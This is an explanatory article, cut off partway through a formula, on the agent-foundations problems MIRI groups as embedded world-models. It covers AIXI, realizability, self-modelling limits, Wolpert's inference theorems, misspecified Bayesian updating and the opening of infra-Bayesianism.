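# Embedded world-models: do the difficulties of an agent smaller than its world form one problem?

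## What did MIRI group together as embedded world-models?

Embedded world-models are a group of open problems in the theory of rational agents, where an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. The problems concern an agent that tries to model a world of which it is a small part. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, introduced the name in 2018. Their text on these problems, *Embedded World-Models*, is part of a longer survey of what they call embedded agency. An article version followed in early 2019, and they substantially revised all versions in August 2020, according to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page. The change list in *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* shows that much of the new material on world-models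 explains why logic and probability theory fit together poorly.

The problems are hard to see without knowing the standard theory they challenge, which describes an agent that learns by Bayes' law. The most ambitious version of that theory describes an imaginary agent called AIXI.

### How a Bayesian agent learns

A Bayesian agent begins with a hypothesis space, which is a set of possible worlds, and a prior, which is the probability it gives each of them before it has seen any evidence. Each hypothesis must declare how probable it makes every possible observation. When the agent observes *e*, it revises its probability for each hypothesis *h* by Bayes' law:

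$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

A hypothesis that made *e* likely gains, one that made *e* unlikely loses, and one that excluded *e* drops to zero for good.

Suppose an agent watches a device that prints one digit per second. It considers three hypotheses and gives each a prior of one third: the device prints only ones, it alternates between one and zero starting with one, or it prints ones and zeros at random like a fair coin. The device prints a one. This was certain under the first two hypotheses and had a probability of one half under the third, so the agent's probabilities become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then the device prints another one. This rules out alternation, and the agent gives 0.8 to "only ones" and 0.2 to the coin.

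This procedure learns only by moving probability among hypotheses that were there from the start. Its strongest guarantees therefore assume realizability, which means that the true world is in the hypothesis space and has nonzero prior probability. Game theorists speak of a "grain of truth" when a player gives some probability to how the other players actually behave.

Realizability gives strong guarantees. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem that goes back to Blackwell and Dubins (1962). If the true world has positive prior probability, then with probability one the agent's predictions about the entire future converge to the true probabilities, along the course of action the agent follows. This holds even if the world changes its behaviour over time or contains other agents that are learning. The agent's total prediction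 loss also has an upper bound proportional to log(1/*w*), where *w* is the prior probability of the true world. This bound grows slowly as *w* shrinks, and is only twice as large for a prior of one in a million as for one in a thousand.

Bayes' law also assumes that the agent knows *P*(*e*|*h*), which means it must already have worked out what each hypothesis implies about each observation. This is trivial for the printing device but far from trivial for a hypothesis that consists of the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. Classical theory removes the difficulty by assuming that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

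### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed which worlds an agent should consider if it knows nothing about where it is. In his setting, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe it in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, an agent receives one bit per turn from an environment separate from it and must predict the bits that follow. The hypotheses are all the computable environments, those that some computer program could generate. A program of length ℓ bits receives the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, which is the chance that a universal machine, a computer able to run any program, would read that program from a series of coin flips. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program starts out 1,024 times as probable as a 20-bit one. The resulting Solomonoff prior gives simpler worlds more weight and excludes no computable one. In 1978,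 as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) recounts, Solomonoff showed that a predictor with this prior converges rapidly to the true probabilities whenever a computable distribution generates the data.

Prediction is only half of what an agent does. Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to agents that act, and Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described the result, AIXI, as a union of two theories. Sequential decision theory finds the best actions when the probabilities of the environment are known, and Solomonoff's theory supplies probabilities when they are not. The simplest version fits in one line. Slightly abbreviated, the formula that Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives is this:

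$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}R\,W,\qquad W=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,x_1\dots x_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The agent and the environment take turns. In cycle *k* the agent performs an action *a<sub>k</sub>*, and the environment returns *x<sub>k</sub>*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Rewards may be rare. In chess, for example, the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The last cycle is *m*.

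The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The letter *q* stands for a program that might be the environment, and 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> is its Solomonoff weight. The last sum includes *q* only if the universal machine *U*, running *q* on the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>m</sub>*, prints exactly the listed observations and rewards. Some of these are already in the past, and AIXI learns by dropping the programs that would have printed something different. The sum, *W*, is the combined weight of the programs that would bring about one particular future.

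*R* is the total reward in that future, from cycle *k* to cycle *m*. Each sum over observations and rewards averages over the environment's possible responses, and each "max" picks the best action available at that point. Sums and maxima alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan. The weights need not add up to one, because dividing them all by the same number would not change which action is best.

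*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. Another agent may well do better in any single environment. No computer can run AIXI, because its actions are only limit-computable. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but one never knows whether they have settled yet.

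Every world that AIXI considers is computable, while AIXI itself is not. AIXI is therefore never an inhabitant of the worlds it considers.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this gap in *Embedded Agents* with two cartoon figures. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, so he can only be unsure which game he is playing. Once he knows that, he knows what every sequence of button presses would do. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

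AIXI is the mathematical version of Alexei. "Embedded Agency" calls such agents dualistic because they stand outside their world and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Meulemans and colleagues use the more recent term "decoupled".

Emmy is playing real life. Her world contains her, and she has no controller. Whichever action she chooses is one more fact about that world, and she consists of the same material as everything else in it. She is also much smaller than it is. Demski and Garrabrant list what an agent larger than its environment can do:

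- carry a complete and exact model of its surroundings;
- work out in advance where each action open to it would lead;
- where it is uncertain, keep all the possible versions of those surroundings in mind at once.

Emmy can't do any of these, "at least not in any straightforward way", partly because a complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of her.

Hutter had noticed that giving AIXI a body raises questions. In the 2012 essay, he imagined a humanoid robot released into human society with an AIXI brain and a reward that depended partly on its battery level. He wrote that without a teacher the robot would run out of battery. He also asked whether AIXI has and uses a model of itself that includes its own algorithm, but left the question open.

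Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that AIXI defines rational behaviour using an agent far bigger than the world it has to learn about. Such a model may teach us a good deal about approximate Bayesian learning and still leave out what is peculiar to Emmy's position. They do not object that AIXI is impossible to run, because a model that can never run can still help us understand things that can. They want the kind of understanding of Emmy that AIXI gives of Alexei, and they would accept a model that was just as impossible to run.

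### The seven problems

The authors place seven problems under the heading of embedded world-models, in this order:

1. Realizability, or the grain of truth problem: the real world is not in the agent's hypothesis space.
2. Logical uncertainty: the agent is unsure about facts that follow from what it already knows but that it has not yet worked out. It might know the exact physics and starting state of its universe and still be unable to derive what happens next.
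3. High-level models: the agent needs models that deal in tables and chairs, because it cannot track every particle.
4. Multi-level models: the agent has several models of one world at different levels of detail, and needs rules for moving between them.
5. Ontological crises: the agent's goals refer to things that turn out to be absent from its better model of the world.
6. Naturalized induction: the agent must learn a model of the world that includes the agent as a physical part.
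7. Anthropic reasoning: the agent must reason about its situation while unsure how many copies of itself exist.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss self-reference, the trouble that arises when a model is part of the world it represents, in a separate passage but don't include it in their list. They credit reflective oracles with a very general solution to the grain of truth problem and cite logical induction as an early attempt at a theory of logical uncertainty. They name no comparable result for the other five problems.

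They give two reasons why all this is hard, and say that each ruins theoretical guarantees. One is that the true universe is missing from the agent's hypothesis space. The printing device gives a small example. Suppose it prints ones with a zero at every thousandth place, which none of the three hypotheses allows. When the first zero appears, the probability of "only ones" drops to zero. The coin is then the only hypothesis left, so the agent becomes certain of it, and no later digit can change its mind.

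The other reason is that an embedded agent has to make non-Bayesian updates. An agent with room for only a few hypotheses must be able to think of new ones later, and Bayes' law has no step for that. It must also change its beliefs when it works something out by thinking longer, without any new observation. Giving up Bayesian updating is a problem because it is the main known way to keep an agent's decisions consistent over time. The standard argument for it uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money however things turn out. Demski and Garrabrant take this argument to mean that an agent with any other rule will act on Monday at least slightly at cross purposes with its actions on Tuesday.

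### How much unity the authors claim

Demski and Garrabrant derive the whole subject of embedded agency from four features of agents like Emmy. Such agents have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about themselves and improve themselves, and they are made of parts similar to the rest of the environment. They call these features "very entangled". For example, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which would mean its channels are no longer well defined.

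Demski and Garrabrant draw four subproblems from the four features. Decision theory concerns what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world. The problem of embedded world-models is how to model a world too big to fit in the agent's head. Robust delegation concerns how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, or grow into one, without losing its goals. Subsystem alignment concerns how an agent can keep its own parts from working against it. Demski and Garrabrant write that these "are not four separate problems" but subproblems of one unified concept.

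That claim is about the four parts of embedded agency. "Embedded Agency" makes a weaker claim about the seven problems inside embedded world-models. It calls them a "cluster" and summarizes them in two strands. Models must fit inside an agent much smaller than the world, and they must "also" take the point of view of an observer inside it. The paper presents high-level models as a consequence of the world's size, ties anthropic reasoning to the inside view, and connects logical uncertainty to realizability through a result in logic. Ontological crises fit less obviously into either strand, since an agent outside its world could also discover that the things it values have no place in its best model.

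The remark that embedded agents "need to solve several problems that are different in kind" from approximate Bayesian updating fits awkwardly with the talk of a unified concept. The two are compatible, though, because several problems can arise from one fact about an agent and still need separate solutions. The remark contrasts Emmy's problems with AIXI's and leaves open how much Emmy's problems differ from one another.

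MIRI chose to group realistic world-models with logical uncertainty, which its earlier research agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, had listed as separate topics. But the agenda already described reasoning about an environment that contains the reasoner as "inherently a problem of reasoning under logical uncertainty".

If the seven problems share a cause, progress on one should help with the others, and the existing partial answers should fit together into a single account of an agent like Emmy. If they don't share one, the cluster is only a list of things that AIXI leaves out.

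## Does being part of the world rule out an exact model of it?

The seven problems have a common cause only if being part of a world stops an agent from modelling that world exactly. Demski and Garrabrant argue briefly that it does. An exact model of the world would have to include the agent, and that part alone would take up all the room the agent has. They conclude that an agent "can't fit inside its own head".

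If this argument needs no further assumptions, every embedded agent lacks the true world among its hypotheses just by being part of that world. Otherwise, the further assumptions, rather than embeddedness itself, may cause the difficulty, and they may differ from one problem to the next.

### Counting states

Counting states is one way to make the argument precise. Suppose the state of a world is a string of *n* bits, and *k* of those bits make up the agent. The world then has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states and the agent has 2<sup>*k*</sup>. When *k* is less than *n*, the agent cannot have a distinct state for each state of the world.

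If a world has three bits and two of them make up the agent, the world has eight possible states and the agent has four. When the agent's bits are 01, the world is in state 010 or 011, and the agent is the same in both cases. The agent could copy the outside bit into one of its own, but then it has only one bit left for everything else, including any record of itself. Giving the agent a third bit doesn't help, because that bit is also part of the world, which then has four bits. If an agent of 1,000 bits lives in a world of a million bits, each of the agent's states is compatible with 2<sup>999,000</sup> states of the world.

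Philosophers of physics know a general version of this result. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The proof covers classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or not. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), the reason is obvious in the classical case: the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole system.

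The theorem is about all the states, and an agent may not need to cover them all. If the laws of the three-bit world make the outside bit always equal the agent's first bit, only four states can ever occur, and the agent's own state determines which one it is in. More importantly, the argument depends on how many states are possible, not on how long a description of the world has to be. A world with an astronomical number of possible states can still follow from a rule and a starting point that fit on one page.

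### Programs that contain their own description

Readers questioned the premise early on. One commenter on MIRI's original post doubted that an embedded agent must lack an exact model, and asked what the authors were assuming. Another objection appeals to quines, which are programs that print their own complete text. An English sentence can do the same thing:

> Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks:"

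Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the instruction itself. The quine uses the same words twice, once as an instruction and once as material to copy, so it can contain its own description without needing an endless series of descriptions within descriptions.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 makes the trick general. Let *f* be any computable procedure that turns one program into another. The theorem guarantees a program *e* that behaves exactly like its own transformed version:

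$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

Here φ<sub>*e*</sub> is the function that program *e* computes. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, if *f* turns any text *x* into a program that prints *x*, then *e* is a quine. If *f* instead turns *x* into a procedure for building the machine that *x* describes, *e* is a machine that builds copies of itself, like the one John von Neumann designed.

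The objection applies this to agents. Two programs can behave identically but differ greatly in length. Suppose an agent program A′ is 100 lines long, and its world W(A′) is a 1,000-line program that contains A′. A′ is too short to include the text of W(A′). But another program, A, might behave exactly like A′ and include all 1,000 lines of W(A′) plus some of its own, which would make it longer than the world. An agent that knows itself as A then has an exact model of the world in which it lives as A′. To use the model, it must work out that A and A′ always do the same thing, and therefore that its own decision is also that of the A′ in the model.

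A fair reply is that Demski and Garrabrant's sentence was about modelling the world "in every detail". If those details include the agent's actual memory, then the program in the world is A′, with its 100 lines, and A is only a longer description of it. A′ can reconstruct W(A′) only if the 900 lines outside it follow from fewer than 100, and even then it needs somewhere to write the result.

The conclusion therefore still partly holds, but for a different reason. An agent can include itself in its model using very little extra space, because the quine trick works for any program. The difficulty is fitting in the rest of the world, which has to be regular enough to compress. Demski and Garrabrant use the trick themselves when they discuss decision theory. In their example, an agent chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, a universe pays out whichever it takes, and the two programs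 refer to each other by quining. That universe easily fits inside the agent because it contains almost nothing besides the agent.

*Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) covers both the limits embedded observers face when they try to measure themselves and the ability of a deterministic system that can run any program to contain a complete theory of itself. Both are possible because a theory can be a short text, whereas measurement concerns the system's current state.

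Some readers pointed out that parts of a fractal can be exact miniatures of the whole, so part of an infinitely detailed world could be a perfect copy of all of it. This is correct, but only because such a world is infinite. A corner of a fractal has as many points as the entire shape, just as the even numbers can be paired one-to-one with all the whole numbers. In a finite world, no smaller part can be an exact copy of the whole, and an agent with finite memory could not be such a copy even in an infinite world.

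Infinite worlds can also repeat themselves in a way that would help a finite agent. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) describes a set of tiles that simulates itself, meaning that large blocks of tiles fit together by the same rules as single tiles. Each block contains a program that enforces the rules and uses its own text. The paper notes that this isn't circular, because one can write the program's instructions before knowing its full text. A finite block thus contains the complete rules of an infinite plane, though not the layout of the whole plane.

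### Three senses of "smaller"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "smaller", which can refer to the number of states, the length of a description or the amount of computation. A part of a finite world has fewer states than the whole if the rest can vary independently, but it doesn't always have a shorter description. For example, one line can describe a library of every possible million-letter book, but describing a typical book from it takes about a million letters.

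| How the agent is smaller | What it cannot do | What it may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| It has fewer states than the world. | Have a distinct state for every state the world could be in | Store a rule and a starting point from which the actual state follows |
| It has less room than the world's shortest description needs. | Hold any exact model of the world | Hold an approximate model, or an exact model of some part |
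| It computes less in a given time than the world's events would take to simulate. | Work out in general what will happen before it happens | Hold an exact model, and predict exactly wherever there is a shortcut |

Shortcuts are common in some worlds. In the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule, a small pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, anyone can work out where it will be after four million steps without simulating any of them. Most patterns in the game have no such shortcut.

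Demski and Garrabrant listed three things that an embedded agent cannot do in any straightforward way, and a different kind of smallness makes each one difficult. An exact model is impossible only if the world's shortest description is too long for the agent. Thinking through the consequences of every action takes too much computation. Keeping every possible version of the world in mind at once requires enough memory for all of them, even though a short rule, such as the definition of the Solomonoff prior, can define them all.

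Later in the same survey, they concede that an agent smaller than its world "might know the true physics and initial conditions" but be able to infer the consequences only very roughly. They add that a Bayesian would not normally call this knowledge, because Bayesian theory assumes logical omniscience. For such an agent, realizability holds and the remaining problem is logical uncertainty. An agent can therefore have at least one of the seven problems without having another.

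A second commenter on MIRI's post defended the emphasis on size by citing the Conant-Ashby theorem, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. On this reading, an agent whose model does not match the world's structure will choose worse actions than it could have. But most goals don't require such a complete match, because an agent needs to model only what affects the results it cares about, and that may be a small part of the world. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room at 20 degrees without representing the furniture.

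### Simulating the universe from inside it

An agent with an exact description still has to run it, which raises the worry about regress again. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that no computer can simulate the universe it belongs to. The simulation would have to include the computer, which would be running a simulation that includes the computer, and so on without end.

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proved that a universe can simulate itself despite this. His model universe consists of a computer and its surroundings. The surroundings have a finite number of states, and the computer's memory can grow whenever it needs more. The universe obeys computable laws, and the computer can run any program. Write *g*(Δ*t*, *w*, *n*) for the state of the whole universe after a time Δ*t*, if the surroundings begin in state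 *w* and the computer begins with program *n*. A version of Kleene's theorem then supplies a program *n*\* for which

$$T^{\,n^*}(w)=g(\Delta t,\,w,\,n^*)\quad\text{for every } w$$

The left side is the output of *n*\* when it reads the state of its surroundings. The right side is the state of the whole universe at time Δ*t*, including the computer running *n*\*. Wolpert also showed that *n*\* always finishes and that another program can construct it.

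The regress ends because the simulation lags behind the world. Suppose the computer needs ten steps to simulate one step of the universe. When it works out the state of the universe at step 100, the computer inside the simulation has simulated the world up to step 10. The computer inside that second simulation has reached step 1, and the next one down has not finished its first step. Each answer therefore arrives after the moment it describes. Without this delay, the finished record would have to contain all of itself and the rest of the universe.

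The computer also needs memory that can grow, so the lemma does not contradict the counting argument. The lemma helps an agent with fixed memory only if the agent's world compresses well. Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets his conditions, and he notes that cosmology may rule out such a computer.

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert had already found a limit that no amount of memory removes. He defined an inference device by two functions of the universe's entire history. The setup function gives how the device starts out, including its program, its data and the question it faces. The conclusion function gives its final answer, yes or no. The device infers a quantity if, for every possible value, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. The definition covers instruments that observe the present, computers that predict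 the future and records of the past.

For every such device there is a yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer. For example, a computer in a deterministic universe might have to answer a question at noon by showing "yes" or "no" on its screen. Each possible state of the universe at noon in which the screen shows "yes" leads to some state at one o'clock. The question is whether the universe at one o'clock will be in a state other than these. If the screen shows "yes", the universe will be in one of these states, so the answer is wrong. If the screen shows "no", the universe will be in a different state, provided that different states at noon never lead to the same state later, so that answer is wrong too.

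More time does not help. A program that already contains the right answer does not help either, because the computer would still have to display that answer. The result doesn't depend on the laws of physics. According to *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), such limits would hold even for agents that could send signals faster than light or compute what no ordinary computer can.

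Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot infer each other's answers if each can be set up in any way, however the other is set up. At most one device in a universe can be what he calls a strong inference device, which can work out another device's answer for any setup of that device. He concluded that Laplace was wrong, "in a limited sense", to think that enough knowledge of the present would make the future perfectly predictable.

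However, the theorem rules out only a device that is infallible about everything. Such a device is impossible because its answer is itself a fact about the world. For any single question, some possible device gives the right answer. The theorem does not rule out an agent that holds an exact model, and it is consistent with the later lemma, in which the computer reports on an earlier state of itself. There is a further problem in worlds where other things also react to the answer.

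### The big world hypothesis

Continual learning, the study of agents that never stop learning, has its own version of the premise, called the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn one fixed best solution and should keep adapting. Researchers usually impose this limit by hand, for example by restricting the agent's memory. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the fact that the agent is embedded in the world.

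Their agent lives in what they call a universal-local environment. "Universal" means that the environment can run any program, and "local" means that the same rule applies everywhere and each place responds only to its neighbourhood. Their example is the Game of Life, which has an infinite grid. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, and patterns on the grid can act as a general-purpose computer. The agent is a finite group of cells that hold its inputs, internal state and outputs, and these cells follow the same rule as the rest of the grid.

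They prove that such an agent always has finite capacity, and that there is behaviour it cannot produce. For instance, if its internal state occupies ten binary cells, it has 1,024 possible internal states. Without new input it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps, so it cannot generate a pattern with a longer cycle. A larger agent can do more, but never as much as the environment. The agent may also be slower than its world, because one step of its processing can take several environment steps.

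This is close to the counting argument, but with an infinite world instead of an *n*-bit one. A finite dualistic agent would have the same limits on its behaviour. Embedding guarantees that the world is larger than the agent, however large the agent grows, but it does not rule out an exact description of the world. The rule of the Game of Life fits in two sentences, so an agent on the grid could store it, along with the starting pattern if that is simple enough.

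Lewandowski and colleagues go on to ask what such an agent should do with its limited capacity. They propose a measure called interactivity, which compares two ways of describing the agent's next *T* steps of behaviour:

$$\mathbb{I}_T=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

*K* is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to describe its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but follows from what came before.

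They prove that the best achievable score rises with capacity, and that an agent seeking a high score does worse if it stops learning. Their proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates the behaviour, but they define behaviour to include inputs from the environment. An environment that kept repeating one very long random message could give even a tiny agent a high score. The limit is therefore most convincing for an agent whose only input is its own past actions.

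They tested that case. Since no program can compute *K* in general, they used prediction errors instead. The score became the error of a predictor frozen at the present step minus the error of one that keeps learning over the next ten steps. There was no outside environment, and the agent saw only its previous action, which was a list of 1,000 numbers. Neural networks with up to four layers chose the actions. Some were deep linear networks, which only multiply and add, and others were nonlinear networks, which also apply ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero.

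The linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, which a simple predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. The nonlinear networks collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider raised the score slightly, and making them deeper raised it a lot. Lewandowski and colleagues caution that training through ten steps of a four-layer network is like training a network 40 layers deep, and that the resulting instability may explain part of the nonlinear networks' failure. The experiment has no world outside the agent, so it compares ways of continuing to learn but doesn't test how well any of them would track a world too big to model.

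## What goes wrong when the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses?

An embedded agent can hold an exact model of its world only if that world compresses well. Usually all of its hypotheses will be false, and it will have to predict and act anyway. It can still apply Bayes' law, and one guarantee about its predictions remains valid.

### What survives

Suppose a predictor loses log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits when an event to which it gave probability *p* happens. It loses nothing on an event it was certain of, one bit on an event it gave probability one half, and three bits on an event it gave probability one eighth. Because probabilities multiply, losses add, and the total loss on a sequence of observations *e* depends only on the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

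A Bayesian agent's probability for *e*, written *M*(*e*), is the average of its hypotheses' probabilities, weighted by the prior. No term in that average is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

$$M(e)=\sum_{h'}P(h')\,P(e\mid h')\;\ge\;P(h)\,P(e\mid h)\quad\text{for every } h$$

Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives a bound on the agent's loss:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(e)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{P(e\mid h)}+\log_2\frac{1}{P(h)}$$

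The left side is the agent's total loss. The first term on the right is what the agent would have lost by trusting *h* from the start, and the last term is the most it can lose by not having known to trust *h*. If *h* had a prior of 1/1024, that is 10 bits, whether the sequence has a hundred observations or a billion. (Demski and Garrabrant write the bound as log *P*(*h*), which drops the minus sign.)

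This derivation makes no reference to the true world. Demski and Garrabrant suggest treating the hypotheses as experts. The agent shifts its trust towards the experts who predict well, so it never falls far behind the best of them. Under the Solomonoff prior, the experts include every computable predictor. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI need not assume a computable world to predict well, because it will do about as well as any algorithm anyone could have used instead.

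The bound is only relative, however. It keeps the agent close to its best hypothesis, and that hypothesis may be poor.

### Two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent allows only two hypotheses: the coin lands heads one third of the time, or two thirds of the time. The agent starts with equal probabilities. A head is twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds and each tail halves them. The odds after any number of tosses are

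$$2^{\,\text{heads}-\text{tails}}$$

The exponent moves up or down by one at each toss, with equal chances, so it follows a random walk. With probability one, it returns to zero infinitely often and also reaches every other integer. When heads are ten ahead, the agent assigns a probability of more than 99.9 percent to the two-thirds hypothesis. When tails are ten ahead, it is just as sure of the one-third hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses, the chance that it is at least this sure of one or the other is about 93 percent, but it will keep switching between them forever.

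The loss bound holds throughout, so the agent's total loss never exceeds that of the better of its two hypotheses by more than one bit. But each hypothesis loses an average of 1.085 bits per toss, while a predictor that assigns heads and tails equal probability loses one bit, so the gap between the agent's total loss and that predictor's grows without limit.

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) describes the same effect with biases of 0.4 and 0.6, under the name "fair-coin paradox", in a study of why Bayesian methods produce spurious probabilities for evolutionary trees. The two hypotheses have to be wrong in opposite directions. An agent choosing between 0.4 and 0.42 would settle on 0.42, which is closer to the truth. The hypotheses also have to be equally wrong for the swinging to be endless. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) points out that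 if the coin is slightly biased, one of two such hypotheses is better and the agent eventually settles on it, though this may take longer than it would if the true bias were among its hypotheses.

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that generates the data. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), Bayesian updating then tends to concentrate probability on the best available approximations, meaning those that make the data most likely. If several approximations tie, the agent's probability can move back and forth among them forever, a result the paper credits to Berk (1966).

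Collecting more data does not fix a set of hypotheses that leaves out the true world. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a bad prior is the lesser problem in models with finitely many parameters, because its influence shrinks as the data grow.

### Calibration, averages, hidden quantities and causes

Demski and Garrabrant list four more failures without proofs. Small examples are enough to show how each one comes about.

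An agent is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of two thirds happen about two thirds of the time. The agent with the fair coin is not calibrated, because on almost every toss its probability for heads is close to either one third or two thirds, and heads comes up half the time in both cases.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a worse case. An agent assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. After *s* heads in *n* tosses, its probability for another head is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the agent never notices the pattern, but its probability approaches one half, which is a reasonable summary. Now suppose the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last.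 After the four heads, the agent has seen five heads in seven tosses and gives heads a probability of 6/9, or two thirds. After the run of sixteen heads, it has seen 21 heads in 31 tosses and gives 22/33, which is again two thirds. The same happens at the end of every run of heads, just before an even longer run of tails, so the agent never arrives at a good approximation.

An agent can settle on the hypothesis that predicts best and still misestimate an average by any amount. Suppose a lottery ticket pays one dollar 1 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth one cent. The agent considers two hypotheses. Under the first, a ticket pays nothing 98 percent of the time, one dollar 1 percent of the time and a billion dollars 1 percent of the time. Under the second, it pays nothing or one dollar with equal probability. The first predicts the actual payouts far better, so the agent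 becomes almost certain of it and values a ticket at about ten million dollars. The rejected hypothesis overvalues a ticket by only 49 cents. Replacing the billion with a larger sum can make the error arbitrarily large without changing the agent's predictive loss.

A latent variable is a quantity that the agent does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, but all the agent's hypotheses imply that it is accurate. The agent can predict the readings perfectly and still be wrong every time about the temperature, which is the latent variable here.

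An agent that lacks the true hypothesis can also be wrong about causes. An agent whose hypotheses leave out air pressure may notice that a falling barometer precedes storms. If its only options are that the barometer causes storms or that the two are unrelated, it will settle on the first because it predicts better. Its forecasts will be good, but it will wrongly expect that holding the needle still would prevent storms.

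### Why good predictions do not guarantee good actions

Even without any confusion about causes, the hypothesis with the lowest predictive loss can lead to the worse decision. Suppose it rains on 60 percent of days, and the agent considers only two hypotheses: that it rains on 45 percent of days, or on 99 percent. The first has an average predictive loss of about 1.04 bits per day and the second about 2.67, mostly because the second gives dry days a probability of only 1 percent. The agent becomes certain of the 45 percent hypothesis, bets on a dry day every morning and loses on 60 percent of days. If it had trusted the other hypothesis, it would have bet on rain and lost on only 40 percent.

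An agent's actions also affect what it observes. It can test all its hypotheses about tomorrow's weather against the same observations tomorrow, but it can't test a hypothesis about what lies behind a door until someone opens it. An agent that never opens the door can predict everything it observes and still be badly wrong about what it is missing. The loss bound applies only to the observations that the agent's actions produce.

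This is why results about AIXI's actions need an assumption that results about its predictions do not. Demski and Garrabrant cite two results about actions. The first is that AIXI earns the most reward on average over the worlds in its own prior, which they call fairly trivial, since it is nearly AIXI's definition. The second is about a version of AIXI that uses Thompson sampling. This agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the long run, this version acts optimally in any environment that behaves like a computer program with access to random numbers.

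Both results assume realizability. The assumption helps Thompson sampling because an agent with the true world among its hypotheses keeps giving it some probability, so it picks that hypothesis from time to time and tries the actions that are in fact best. If the true world is missing, the actions that are best under the available hypotheses may all be bad in the true world, and the agent may never try any others. Demski and Garrabrant say it is unknown whether AIXI does well without realizability.

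*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* assumes that the statistician's model is wrong and recommends checking it against the data with non-Bayesian methods. A statistician can use this remedy because she can think of models outside the set she began with, which an agent consisting only of a prior and Bayes' law can't do.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, the main proposal for changing the theory itself. Its hypotheses are credal sets instead of single probability distributions. A credal set is a closed set of distributions that is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Credal sets are an older idea from the theory of imprecise probability. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Kosoy describes the main novelty as connecting them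 to the theory of agents that learn by acting.

The simplest credal set is a range of probabilities. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses a well-known puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Suppose an agent takes the chance of drawing red to be somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It chooses the action *a* whose worst-case expected reward is highest:

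$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\;\min_{\nu\in\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}\,[\,r(a,b)\,]$$

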